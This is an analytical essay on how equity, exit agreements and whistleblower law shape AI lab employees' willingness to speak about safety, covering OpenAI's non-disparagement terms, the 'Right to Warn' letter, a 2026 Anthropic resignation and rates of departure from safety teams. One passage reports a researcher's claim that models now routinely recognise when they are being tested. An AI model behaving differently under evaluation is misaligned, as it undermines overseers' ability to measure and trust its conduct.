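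Kokotajlo also gave a charitable account of why others signed. Some of his friends signed on their last day without reading everything, since the warning about equity was near the top and the promise not to criticise OpenAI came a couple of pages later. People who did read it may have assumed it was standard practice. He guessed that many accepted an argument he had also found powerful, that they could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway because it would never dare to enforce the agreement. He did not do this himself, partly because he feared breaking the law.

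Kokotajlo believed that one other person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had refused. Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the November letter. When OpenAI dismissed him, he had been there for less than a year and had no vested equity. Kokotajlo was unsure of the details, but as he understood it, OpenAI offered to let some of Aschenbrenner's equity vest if he signed, and he said no. If that is right, Aschenbrenner probably did lose the money, because his case had not caused OpenAI public embarrassment that it needed to undo.

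### Why silence among leavers proves little

Suppose 100 people leave a lab and 40 of them have serious worries about safety. If speaking out costs them no money, perhaps half of the worried will do it. That leaves 80 silent people, of whom 20, or 25%, are worried. Suppose instead that an agreement like OpenAI's deters all but one of the worried from speaking. Then 39 of the 99 silent people are worried, or just over 39%, so their silence should barely change an observer's initial estimate of 40%.

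The secrecy clause made former employees' silence more misleading. Outsiders who did not know about the agreement would have failed to account for it, and so would have judged those who left far more content than they were. Commenters on LessWrong raised the same concern, and one argued that secret non-disparagement agreements should disqualify people from roles in which others might read their silence about a company as approval.

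The people affected were often those best placed to judge. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term AI risks had left by August 2024.

Former employees' silence has been better evidence of their views since OpenAI released them from their non-disparagement terms, though they still have other reasons to stay quiet. Kokotajlo, for example, remained bound by the confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined. A former employee may also want to sell shares in the next tender offer or work with old colleagues again. But a former employee now risks less by criticising OpenAI, so someone who left and did so in 2025 gave weaker evidence of commitment than Kokotajlo did in April 2024.

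### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's message to former staff, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, which leaves current and former employees among the few people able to hold them to account. They considered whistleblower protections inadequate because these mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

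They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by interfering with vested equity;
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let current and former staff raise concerns in public as well, provided they protect trade secrets;
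4. not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth went furthest, although the signers accepted that people should try a proper anonymous process first where one exists.

| Employer | Current staff, named | Current staff, anonymous | Former staff, named | Former staff, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

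Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, and five still worked at the lab they signed under. Of those five, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, gave his name. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, and nobody signed as a current Anthropic employee.

Only four current OpenAI employees signed, compared with the 747 who had signed the letter for Altman's return. This does not show that everyone else refused, because the organisers have not said how many people they asked, and a letter that needs secrecy cannot be sent to a whole company. The anonymity is more informative, because the four hid their names even though OpenAI had just promised to leave vested equity alone. That promise would not help someone who feared losing their job and, with it, their unvested equity. The November signers, by contrast, had wanted to be seen, and their demands protected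 the value of their shares.

The signers gave little detail about what had alarmed them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying press coverage: some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that agreements with their employers might have kept the signers from saying more. That is plausible, and the confidentiality terms were real, but outsiders can't tell whether the agreements kept the signers quiet or they had little more to say.

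### Stock options and whistleblowing in other industries

There is far more evidence on whether equity keeps staff quiet about accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied stock options for employees below the executive level. The share price usually falls when fraud is exposed, so employees with many options have a reason to keep it hidden, and managers who are misreporting have a reason to grant options.

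The researchers began with 784 shareholder class actions filed in the United States against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*. They compared each company's option grants during the alleged misreporting with its grants in other years and with those of similar companies that faced no such allegations. CFO reported that, from the start of the violation to its discovery, misreporting companies granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of their shares, while the comparison companies averaged 1.62%. Fortune (2017) put the increase during misreporting at 14%, much less than the gap between those two averages, perhaps because the 14% figure accounts for other differences between companies.

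Among companies that misreported, those that granted more stock options to ordinary staff while doing so were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations.

This does not prove that the options kept employees quiet. A company with a soaring share price might both grant generous options and be tempted to falsify its accounts, without one causing the other. The sample includes only companies that were sued, so it would miss any fraud that staff hid successfully. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan called its evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

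The amounts per person also look small. At a company worth $1 billion with 1,000 ordinary employees, the gap between 2.49% and 1.62% would give each of them options on about $8,700 worth of shares, and an option is worth less than the share itself. That seems too little to keep someone quiet about a crime. Either something else explains the pattern, or such small amounts do keep people quiet, in which case the effect could be very strong at a frontier lab, where a single employee may have millions at stake.

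Later work gives the study some support. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies did more to flatter their reported earnings when ordinary staff received more of their pay in options. They did this more through business decisions, such as the timing of spending, than through accounting entries. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely. The 2019 paper concerns what staff do to raise profits, not whether they report wrongdoing, but it is evidence that equity affects the conduct of people well below the top.

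Equity could in principle also encourage employees to speak out. The conference paper *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that shareholders gain in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it grows, so people with stock should be more willing to report it. An employee who expects to hold shares for a decade might see an early warning as protecting their value, but one hoping to sell in next month's tender offer would not.

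The comparison with AI labs is also loose because exposing an accounting fraud nearly always hurts the share price, whereas a warning that a model is dangerously capable might attract investors. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, criticism could cost former staff money whether or not it affected the company's value.

### Whistleblower law and company policies up to 2026

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower whose information about a breach of American securities law leads to a large penalty can receive a share of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that undermine this scheme, and in September 2024 it charged seven public companies over agreements with that effect (Securities Lawyer 101, 2024). One of them, a.k.a. Brands, had allowed staff to take part in investigations but made them waive any reward for doing so. Like OpenAI, it had changed the financial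 consequences of speaking up. However, the SEC's rules protect reports about breaches of securities law, and a lab can build a dangerous model without misleading investors.

In a 2024 article for TIME, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed filling that gap with whistleblower protections like those in SB 1047, a California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that year. Ball supported such protections even though he had opposed the bill as a whole.

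California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or to retaliate against them for doing so. The law's thresholds for catastrophic risk include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

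SB 53 partly meets the second demand of the "Right to Warn" signers and does little to meet the third and fourth. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and covers what they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with responsibility inside the company. It gives less protection to an engineer on a product team, and it gives nobody a right to take a warning to a newspaper. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI publicly after leaving, and the law's whistleblower provisions would not have secured that for him.

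Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former workers who report AI security flaws or serious dangers to the public, even if no law has been broken, and employers could not make them waive this protection. Kokotajlo said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that clear legal permission to warn the government would persuade some people to do so, whatever the law said about retaliation. His claim is believable because he had feared breaking the law himself, though he later thought that fear excessive.

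The labs have also adopted voluntary policies. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that it, too, had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out its safety commitments, ruled out any such clause that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. A company can revise a voluntary policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, so an employee with most of their wealth in the company's shares has to judge how long the promise will last.

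At least one former OpenAI researcher has since publicly questioned the company's value while much of his wealth was still tied up in it. In July 2026 Ho, now a start-up founder, told Fortune (2026) that his vested OpenAI equity, which he could not yet sell, was overvalued and that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it". He was worried about the economics of AI labs and did not raise safety.

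## A researcher who left Anthropic before any shares vested

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he had worked there for four months, and staff need six months before any stock vests, so he left with no Anthropic shares. He still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked OpenAI equity he already owned, Coxon lost only the unvested shares that anyone leaving so early would lose, but they would have started to vest if he had stayed two more months.

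### What he accused the labs of

Coxon had spent three years, most of them at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a vast body of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI. He said they were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Stanciuc (2026) set out his argument in more detail in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon said the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not say it was fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

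He reported no cover-up or broken rule, and told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He said models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which was the closest he came to giving inside evidence. He also said that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive and helped people justify pressing ahead.

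So his resignation is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct and better evidence of what he thought of the work. He believed that building more capable models at either lab added to the danger, and Anthropic was paying him partly in shares to build them. Safety and money therefore conflicted for him, but they hardly did for the staff who signed the November 2023 letter.

The researcher named one measure to address the danger, although Forlini (2026) complained in *But he fails to answer the most essential question* that he did not say what anyone should do about it. His sixth post raised "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as paddo noted in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

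### What leaving cost him

Axios did not report the size of his grant, and company-wide averages don't show what a recent recruit received. If the grant vested monthly over four years, $125,000 of every $1 million would have vested when he reached six months. He would have earned that with two more months' work, at three times the ordinary rate of vesting, and could then have resigned and said the same things. To receive the other $875,000, he would have had to spend another three and a half years on work he had come to think dangerous. Anyone who quits a job gives up its future pay, so the first $125,000 is the better measure of his sacrifice.

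By leaving before his shares vested, he spent two fewer months on work he objected to and gave his warning while Anthropic was still preparing to list. Having no shares also made him more believable. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," which he could not have said in November with newly vested stock.

Some critics dispute that Coxon stayed four months. According to a Daily Caller report that paddo cites, he joined in July, and others say he stayed six weeks. If he stayed only six weeks, he would have had to work about twenty more weeks for the same $125,000, which would make giving it up less striking. He would also have had less time to observe the company he was accusing.

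Coxon's OpenAI equity softened the loss. If he spent all but four months of the three years at OpenAI, he was there four times as long as Andrew Ho, the researcher who called his own OpenAI shares overvalued. In *I'm just stuck*, Roytburg (2026) put Ho's holding at about $700,000 after eight months. Coxon's holding could be worth several times that, or much less if he sold some in a tender offer.

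Those shares also complicate his claim to have nothing to gain. If the public took his warning seriously, it might demand laws that cut OpenAI's value. But Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) noted that sceptics suspect talk of catastrophe helps AI companies make their products seem all-powerful, and an OpenAI shareholder would profit if investors came to see the company's products that way. Selling the shares would have removed the doubt, but Ho could not sell his until after OpenAI's listing and lockup, and Coxon may also have been unable to sell.

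A strong job market usually limits how much money people lose by quitting, but Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. If he does, he will also give up pay from other labs, which over several years could be worth more than the Anthropic shares he forfeited. But his announcement was not binding, so where he works in 2028 will be better evidence than his post.

Public attention offset part of what he lost by leaving. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views. He had told TIME he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, as Goertzel noted in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Being well known is a big help to someone starting out in that field.

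But the attention counts against his sacrifice only to the extent that he expected it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about a million. Coxon told an interviewer that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response" (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). But a Wall Street Journal exclusive that quoted him came out 18 minutes before his thread, so he had evidently planned for some attention, though he could hardly have planned for 169 million views. Lichtenberg attributed the reach largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against new data centres earlier in the year. If that is right, the next person to resign cannot count on the same audience.

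His expectations about AI probably made the money worth less to him, as Kokotajlo's had. Parekh (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws* that he had told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Parekh objected that the computing power needed for that won't exist for years.

All of this goes into *C*, the net personal cost in the decision rule. The chance of success, *p*, must have looked tiny if success meant slowing two companies by leaving one of them. Coxon may have hoped to move public opinion instead, or he may have expected no effect. If he left mainly for the relief of no longer taking part, which he would feel whether or not anything else changed, the forfeited shares measure how badly he wanted to stop, not how much he would pay for a safer world. He put something ahead of the money in either case,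 but nobody can say how much money without knowing the size of the grant.

Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects what he calls "doomer" views, thinks Coxon misrepresented his reasons and did not come to fear AI through his work. Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021. The next year he reportedly received a scholarship from a foundation close to effective altruism, though Goertzel concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good possible, and part of it sees AI as a leading threat to humanity's future. Goertzel concluded that Coxon joined the labs to change them from inside and then timed his exit for effect.

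Even if Goertzel is right, this weakens Coxon more as a witness than as an example of conviction, because a fear that someone brought to the job is just as sincere but is weaker evidence of what goes on there. Friends in the movement may also have made leaving easier, but they don't explain why he left before any of his shares vested. If he was planning a campaign, he could have waited two months, unless giving up the shares was part of the message, and in that case he still lost the money.

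### Colleagues and management

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The next day he wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Lichtenberg reported that two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that it was a time for "extreme caution", and two safety staff said the labs should slow down.

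Three named people cannot represent a staff of about 5,300, particularly as all three work on safety. Colleagues who thought Coxon was foolish had little reason to say so in public. Coxon told ABC News he had the impression that people throughout the company talked about the big risks a couple of times a week, and more often in recent months.

Hubinger's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon agreed in public too, so Hubinger's agreement may have been less risky than it might have seemed with a share sale approaching. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to slow down. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN the next day, according to paddo.

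Amodei and Coxon still wanted different things. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had suggested a temporary ban. Coxon had also written that the last stretch towards superintelligence should not start "from a private company's Slack". Under Amodei's plan, as the blogger paddo describes it, Anthropic would decide its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon was more positive, telling ABC News that the essay was "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted.

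Coxon's resignation may have made the essay appear sooner, but Amodei did not need it to get the idea. Anthropic co-founders had already signed a July letter in which more than 1,100 lab employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Politicians responded within about two days, though their statements are far from a binding rule on labs. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, which paddo says Sanders was already drafting. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

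### Why someone might agree and stay

Hubinger and Coxon described the danger in nearly the same terms, yet Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Money may be a reason, but the difference between their jobs may matter more. Coxon's work made models more capable, so given what he believed, quitting helped a little. Hubinger is trying to make models safer, so under the same beliefs, his leaving could do harm. If a pretraining researcher agreed with Coxon but stayed, money or attachment to the work would be a more likely explanation.

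Someone who stays to have influence should be able to point to decisions that their influence changed. They should also leave if the company takes that influence away, as Rosie Campbell did when OpenAI dissolved her team. Their claim would be even more convincing if they named in advance a decision that would make them resign, because outsiders could later check whether they kept their word.

Others may agree with Coxon but think that one person's exit achieves nothing. A conditional pledge could test this, with staff promising to leave only if, say, 500 colleagues promise the same. Anyone who stays only for that reason should be willing to sign, since the pledge doesn't bind them until enough others have joined. Anyone who refuses has another reason to stay, which might be their shares or a belief that the lab would be more dangerous without its most careful people.

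If money keeps staff who share Coxon's fears at a lab, they would tend to resign in the weeks after a large block of shares vests or a lockup ends, and seldom in the weeks before. Attachment to the work would not produce this pattern. A researcher who loves the work would stay even after giving the shares away, and might accept a job with equally good models and colleagues but no equity.

Staff may also share the fear but reject the remedy. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that the outlook is grim if the problems are much harder than that. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan, so he is unlikely to be an optimist, and he and Coxon probably disagree about something other than how hard the problems are. Hubinger may think, for instance, that a ban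 is unattainable.

One test would be to ask staff whether they would support a temporary ban that reliably bound every lab, including those in China. Such a ban would remove the fear of being overtaken but could still lower the value of their shares. Employees who say they continue their work only because rivals would, and who oppose even this ban, must have another reason. It could be a good one, such as not wanting to delay medical advances.

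## Counting departures from safety teams and whole companies

Counting resignations can show whether safety staff leave a lab more often than their colleagues do, and where they go. A single resignation, however costly, shows only one person's priorities. OpenAI is the natural lab to study because many of its safety researchers left in 2024, and a former colleague estimated how many it had before they left.

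### How to turn resignations into a rate

The observer first lists everyone in the group on a given date, such as all the people working on long-term AI risk at a lab on 1 January, and a year later records who has left the company. If *N* people were on the list and *L* of them have left, the departure rate is *L*/*N*. The list excludes people who joined during the year, because otherwise a team that replaced everyone it lost would look stable. People who moved to another team need a separate count, since they may no longer work on safety but have kept their pay and equity.

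The rate means little by itself, because people in technology change jobs often. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026), which tracks careers through online profiles, put attrition at about 9% for engineers at large technology companies and 13% for sales and design staff. Other researchers at the same lab are a better comparison, since they hold the same kind of equity and hear from the same recruiters. If they leave at rate *r*, the safety team would probably have lost about *r* × *N* people anyway. The excess, *L* − *r* × *N*, may have something to do with safety.

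Suppose two labs each have 40 safety researchers and 200 other researchers.

| | Safety researchers who left | Other researchers who left | Safety leavers expected at the others' rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 12 of 40 (30%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Lab B | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Researchers of every kind were leaving Lab A, perhaps because a tender offer had just let them cash out. Hardly anyone left Lab B, perhaps because a large block of shares was about to vest, but safety researchers still left at five times the rate of the others. Someone who looked only at the safety teams would miss this and think Lab A had the bigger problem. A couple of family moves could explain most of an excess of three people, so the observer also has to find out why each person left.

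A useful count of departures records each leaver's stated reason and destination. Reasons might include safety, pay, health or a new company, and many people give none. Destinations might be a rival lab, a start-up, a nonprofit or a job outside AI. The destination is usually better evidence, because anyone can cite safety in a farewell post, but taking a job with lower pay and no equity means giving up money.

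### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in the same week of May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. So 2 of about 27 people, or roughly 7%, resigned that week, although people could easily mistake the end of the team for a mass resignation.

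The two leaders gave very different reasons for leaving. Sutskever wrote that he trusted OpenAI to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and beneficial. Leike posted only "I resigned" on the Tuesday, according to Fortune (2024). On the Friday he explained that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He told his colleagues he was counting on them to change the company's culture, and did not urge them to leave.

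Leike also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, which is easier to check than a complaint about culture. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Most thought the shortage had got worse after the board fight of November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. Either way, chips that OpenAI gives to safety research can't also train or run its products, so safety and revenue were competing for the same chips.

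How much money Leike gave up by leaving is less clear. He published his criticism six days before OpenAI released former staff from its exit agreements, so he may have put vested equity at risk, depending on what he had signed. He then joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2024), where he could work on similar problems and receive shares in a competitor. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he cared more about the research than about staying at OpenAI, but weak evidence of how much money he would have given up for it.

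### Where the figure of "about half" came from

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left by August 2024. He told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained, which makes 14 departures, or 47%. Both of his numbers were approximate, and he had himself left in April, so he must have learned of later departures from outside the company. If the original group had between 28 and 33 members and between 14 and 18 remained, the true rate was between 36% and 58%.

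The publicly known names fit an estimate of this size. Goldman listed eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. Adding Kokotajlo, his former colleague William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner brings the total to 13. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, so if Kokotajlo counted him, at least one of the 14 did not choose to go. *Obsolete*'s "End of an Era" later overstated the estimate, saying Fortune had reported the departure of "more than half" of these employees, when Goldman's article in Fortune had said nearly half.

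To judge whether 14 departures was unusual, we need the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers over the same months. Nobody seems to have published it, but an earlier report by SignalFire (2025) offers a rough substitute. It found that 67% of people who joined OpenAI were still there two years later, which implies that about 18% left each year, or 12.5% in eight months. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost about four people between January and August 2024. If each person decided independently, even ten or more departures would happen by chance in fewer than one in 300 such groups.

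The safety staff did not decide independently, since losing both leaders in a week gave the rest of the team a reason to reconsider staying. It was also an unsettled year for OpenAI's senior staff generally. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of the company's 11 founders remained by September, and Mira Murati left that month along with two key researchers. The safety staff probably did leave at an unusually high rate, but the excess over their closest colleagues may have been smaller than ten.

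Kokotajlo did not know everyone's reasons, but he suspected that most leavers shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described "people sort of individually giving up". The leavers' known next jobs are consistent with wanting to continue safety work elsewhere. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started a company that soon raised $1 billion. These jobs also came with equity, so the moves are better evidence that the leavers disagreed with OpenAI than that they gave up money.

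Hiring further reduced the group's share of OpenAI's staff. At the time of the November 2023 letter, 30 people would have been 3.9% of the company's 770 employees. According to Obsolete, headcount had reached 1,700 by October 2024, and 16 people were less than 1% of that. Even if all 30 had stayed, their share would have fallen to 1.8%. These figures cover only people working on long-term risk, and OpenAI employed others to work on the safety of its existing models.

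### Closures and dismissals at OpenAI since 2024

OpenAI continued to close and rearrange its safety teams. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Early in 2026 it closed its mission alignment team, which it had created to promote its stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven members moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left when OpenAI put the safety teams under a vice president for research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that this was the second such arrangement in less than two years.

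When management closes a safety team, the closure is evidence of what management wants. Evidence about the staff has to come from what they do next. The seven members of the mission alignment team apparently stayed with the company. They may have stayed for their shares, or because they could carry on with much the same work, as Kokotajlo said some former Superalignment researchers had done. In either case, a count of departures would show no loss, even though a safety team had disappeared.

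Dismissals cause a different problem, because the employee did not choose to leave. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident.

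If Balesni is right, the three lost their jobs and any unvested equity over safety. But this is evidence that they put safety ahead of their shares only if they knew they were risking dismissal. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, which suggests that he, at least, did not expect to be fired for it.

Some people outside the safety teams also resign on principle. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. The company told NPR (2026) that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A count of departures from safety teams would miss her resignation. Worse, if she were in the comparison group, her resignation would raise the baseline departure rate and make the excess among safety staff look smaller.

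### Resignations at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 after Google signed a military agreement. He wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the contract did not restrict the use of Google's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January he had begun campaigning to stop Google from serving agencies of the US Department of Homeland Security. He concluded then that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, because a few people who are hard to replace drive the important teams. He thought that losing ten of those people, or even one, might be enough to make Google care. If he was right, a departure rate that counts every leaver equally is a poor measure of the pressure departures put on a lab.

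Turner was thinking mainly of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean left in August 2026. Turner welcomed this as keeping the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the military deal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Dean and three colleagues left to launch a start-up. An observer recording only one reason for Dean's departure would have to choose between "new company" and "unknown".

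Mrinank Sharma resigned as Anthropic's head of safeguards research in February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, and said he wanted work that better reflected his values, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. These reasons go well beyond Anthropic's conduct. He had joined in August 2023, so on a four-year monthly schedule he would have vested about 62% of his first grant by the time he left, whereas Jacob Coxon had vested nothing. The unvested 38% could have been worth a great deal, so length of service alone doesn't show that Sharma gave up little by leaving.

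The most dramatic departures were at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) counted six of its 12 founders gone by February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. One had left for health reasons, another to start a venture capital firm and a third to join OpenAI. Ba and another founder, Tony Wu, posted friendly farewells, but Tech Brew (2026) noted that Musk made it sound as though he had pushed them out. The Information later reported that every founder except Musk had left, along with more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on the Grok models.

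Eleven of the 12 founders left, or 92%. That is about twice Kokotajlo's figure for OpenAI's safety staff, but there is little sign that the founders left over safety. The 50 departures can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many people worked on Grok in February. They also combine layoffs, firings and resignations, so even a rate would not measure people's choices.

### Retention across whole companies

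SignalFire's 2025 report is the usual source for claims that Anthropic keeps its staff better than its rivals do. It gives the share of new employees still at each company at the end of their second year. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* specified that these employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023. Zeki Data, a British company, has since compared hires with departures among research and advanced engineering staff. Nolan reported Zeki's figures in the article on DeepMind.

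| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Hires per leaver in 2025 (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may be slow to update. The labs were also small when these employees joined, and Semafor warned in *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) that small headcounts and short histories make the labs' retention hard to assess. If Anthropic's figure came from 200 people, chance could move it by five or six percentage points in either direction. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind would then be too small to distinguish from chance, though the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would probably be large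 enough.

Zeki's ratio can also mislead because it depends on hiring as much as on leaving. Two labs of 1,000 people that each lose 100 have both lost a tenth of their staff, but if one hires 2,200 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. If a lab's headcount grows by a fraction *g* in a year and it makes *k* hires for every leaver, the leavers equal *g*/(*k* − 1) of the staff it started with. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%, which gives departures of about 7% and 21%. These estimates are crude because they combine average growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025, but they put the two companies in the same order as SignalFire did.

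Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies through public information and may have missed some. Neither Zeki nor SignalFire published separate figures for departures from safety teams.

Good retention could come from a shared mission, or staff could be staying because they have many unvested shares and expect the price to rise sharply. DeepMind provides a partial test because its staff hold Alphabet shares rather than start-up equity. Its retention was nearly the same as Anthropic's, which is some evidence that start-up equity was not the main reason people stayed. But Fortune (2025) reported that labs were also using strict noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, and these would raise retention regardless of what staff thought of the work.

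Labs can also pay staff to stay. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* (2026), OpenAI gave bonuses of up to $1.5 million to retain people. This made leaving more expensive for anyone who would forfeit a bonus, while the company's faster vesting for recruits reduced what they would lose by leaving early. A later change in OpenAI's departure rate could reflect either policy, even if nobody had changed their mind about safety.

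### Moves between labs

The best-known departure created Anthropic, whose seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, mainly over safety according to former employees. Each founder later became a billionaire, but this is weak evidence about their motives because nobody in 2021 could have counted on that from a new company with no product. They took a financial risk, although leaving together made it easier to raise money and find colleagues. They also went on to build the same kind of technology, so the move is evidence that they wanted to control how a lab develops AI, whether for safety or for other reasons.

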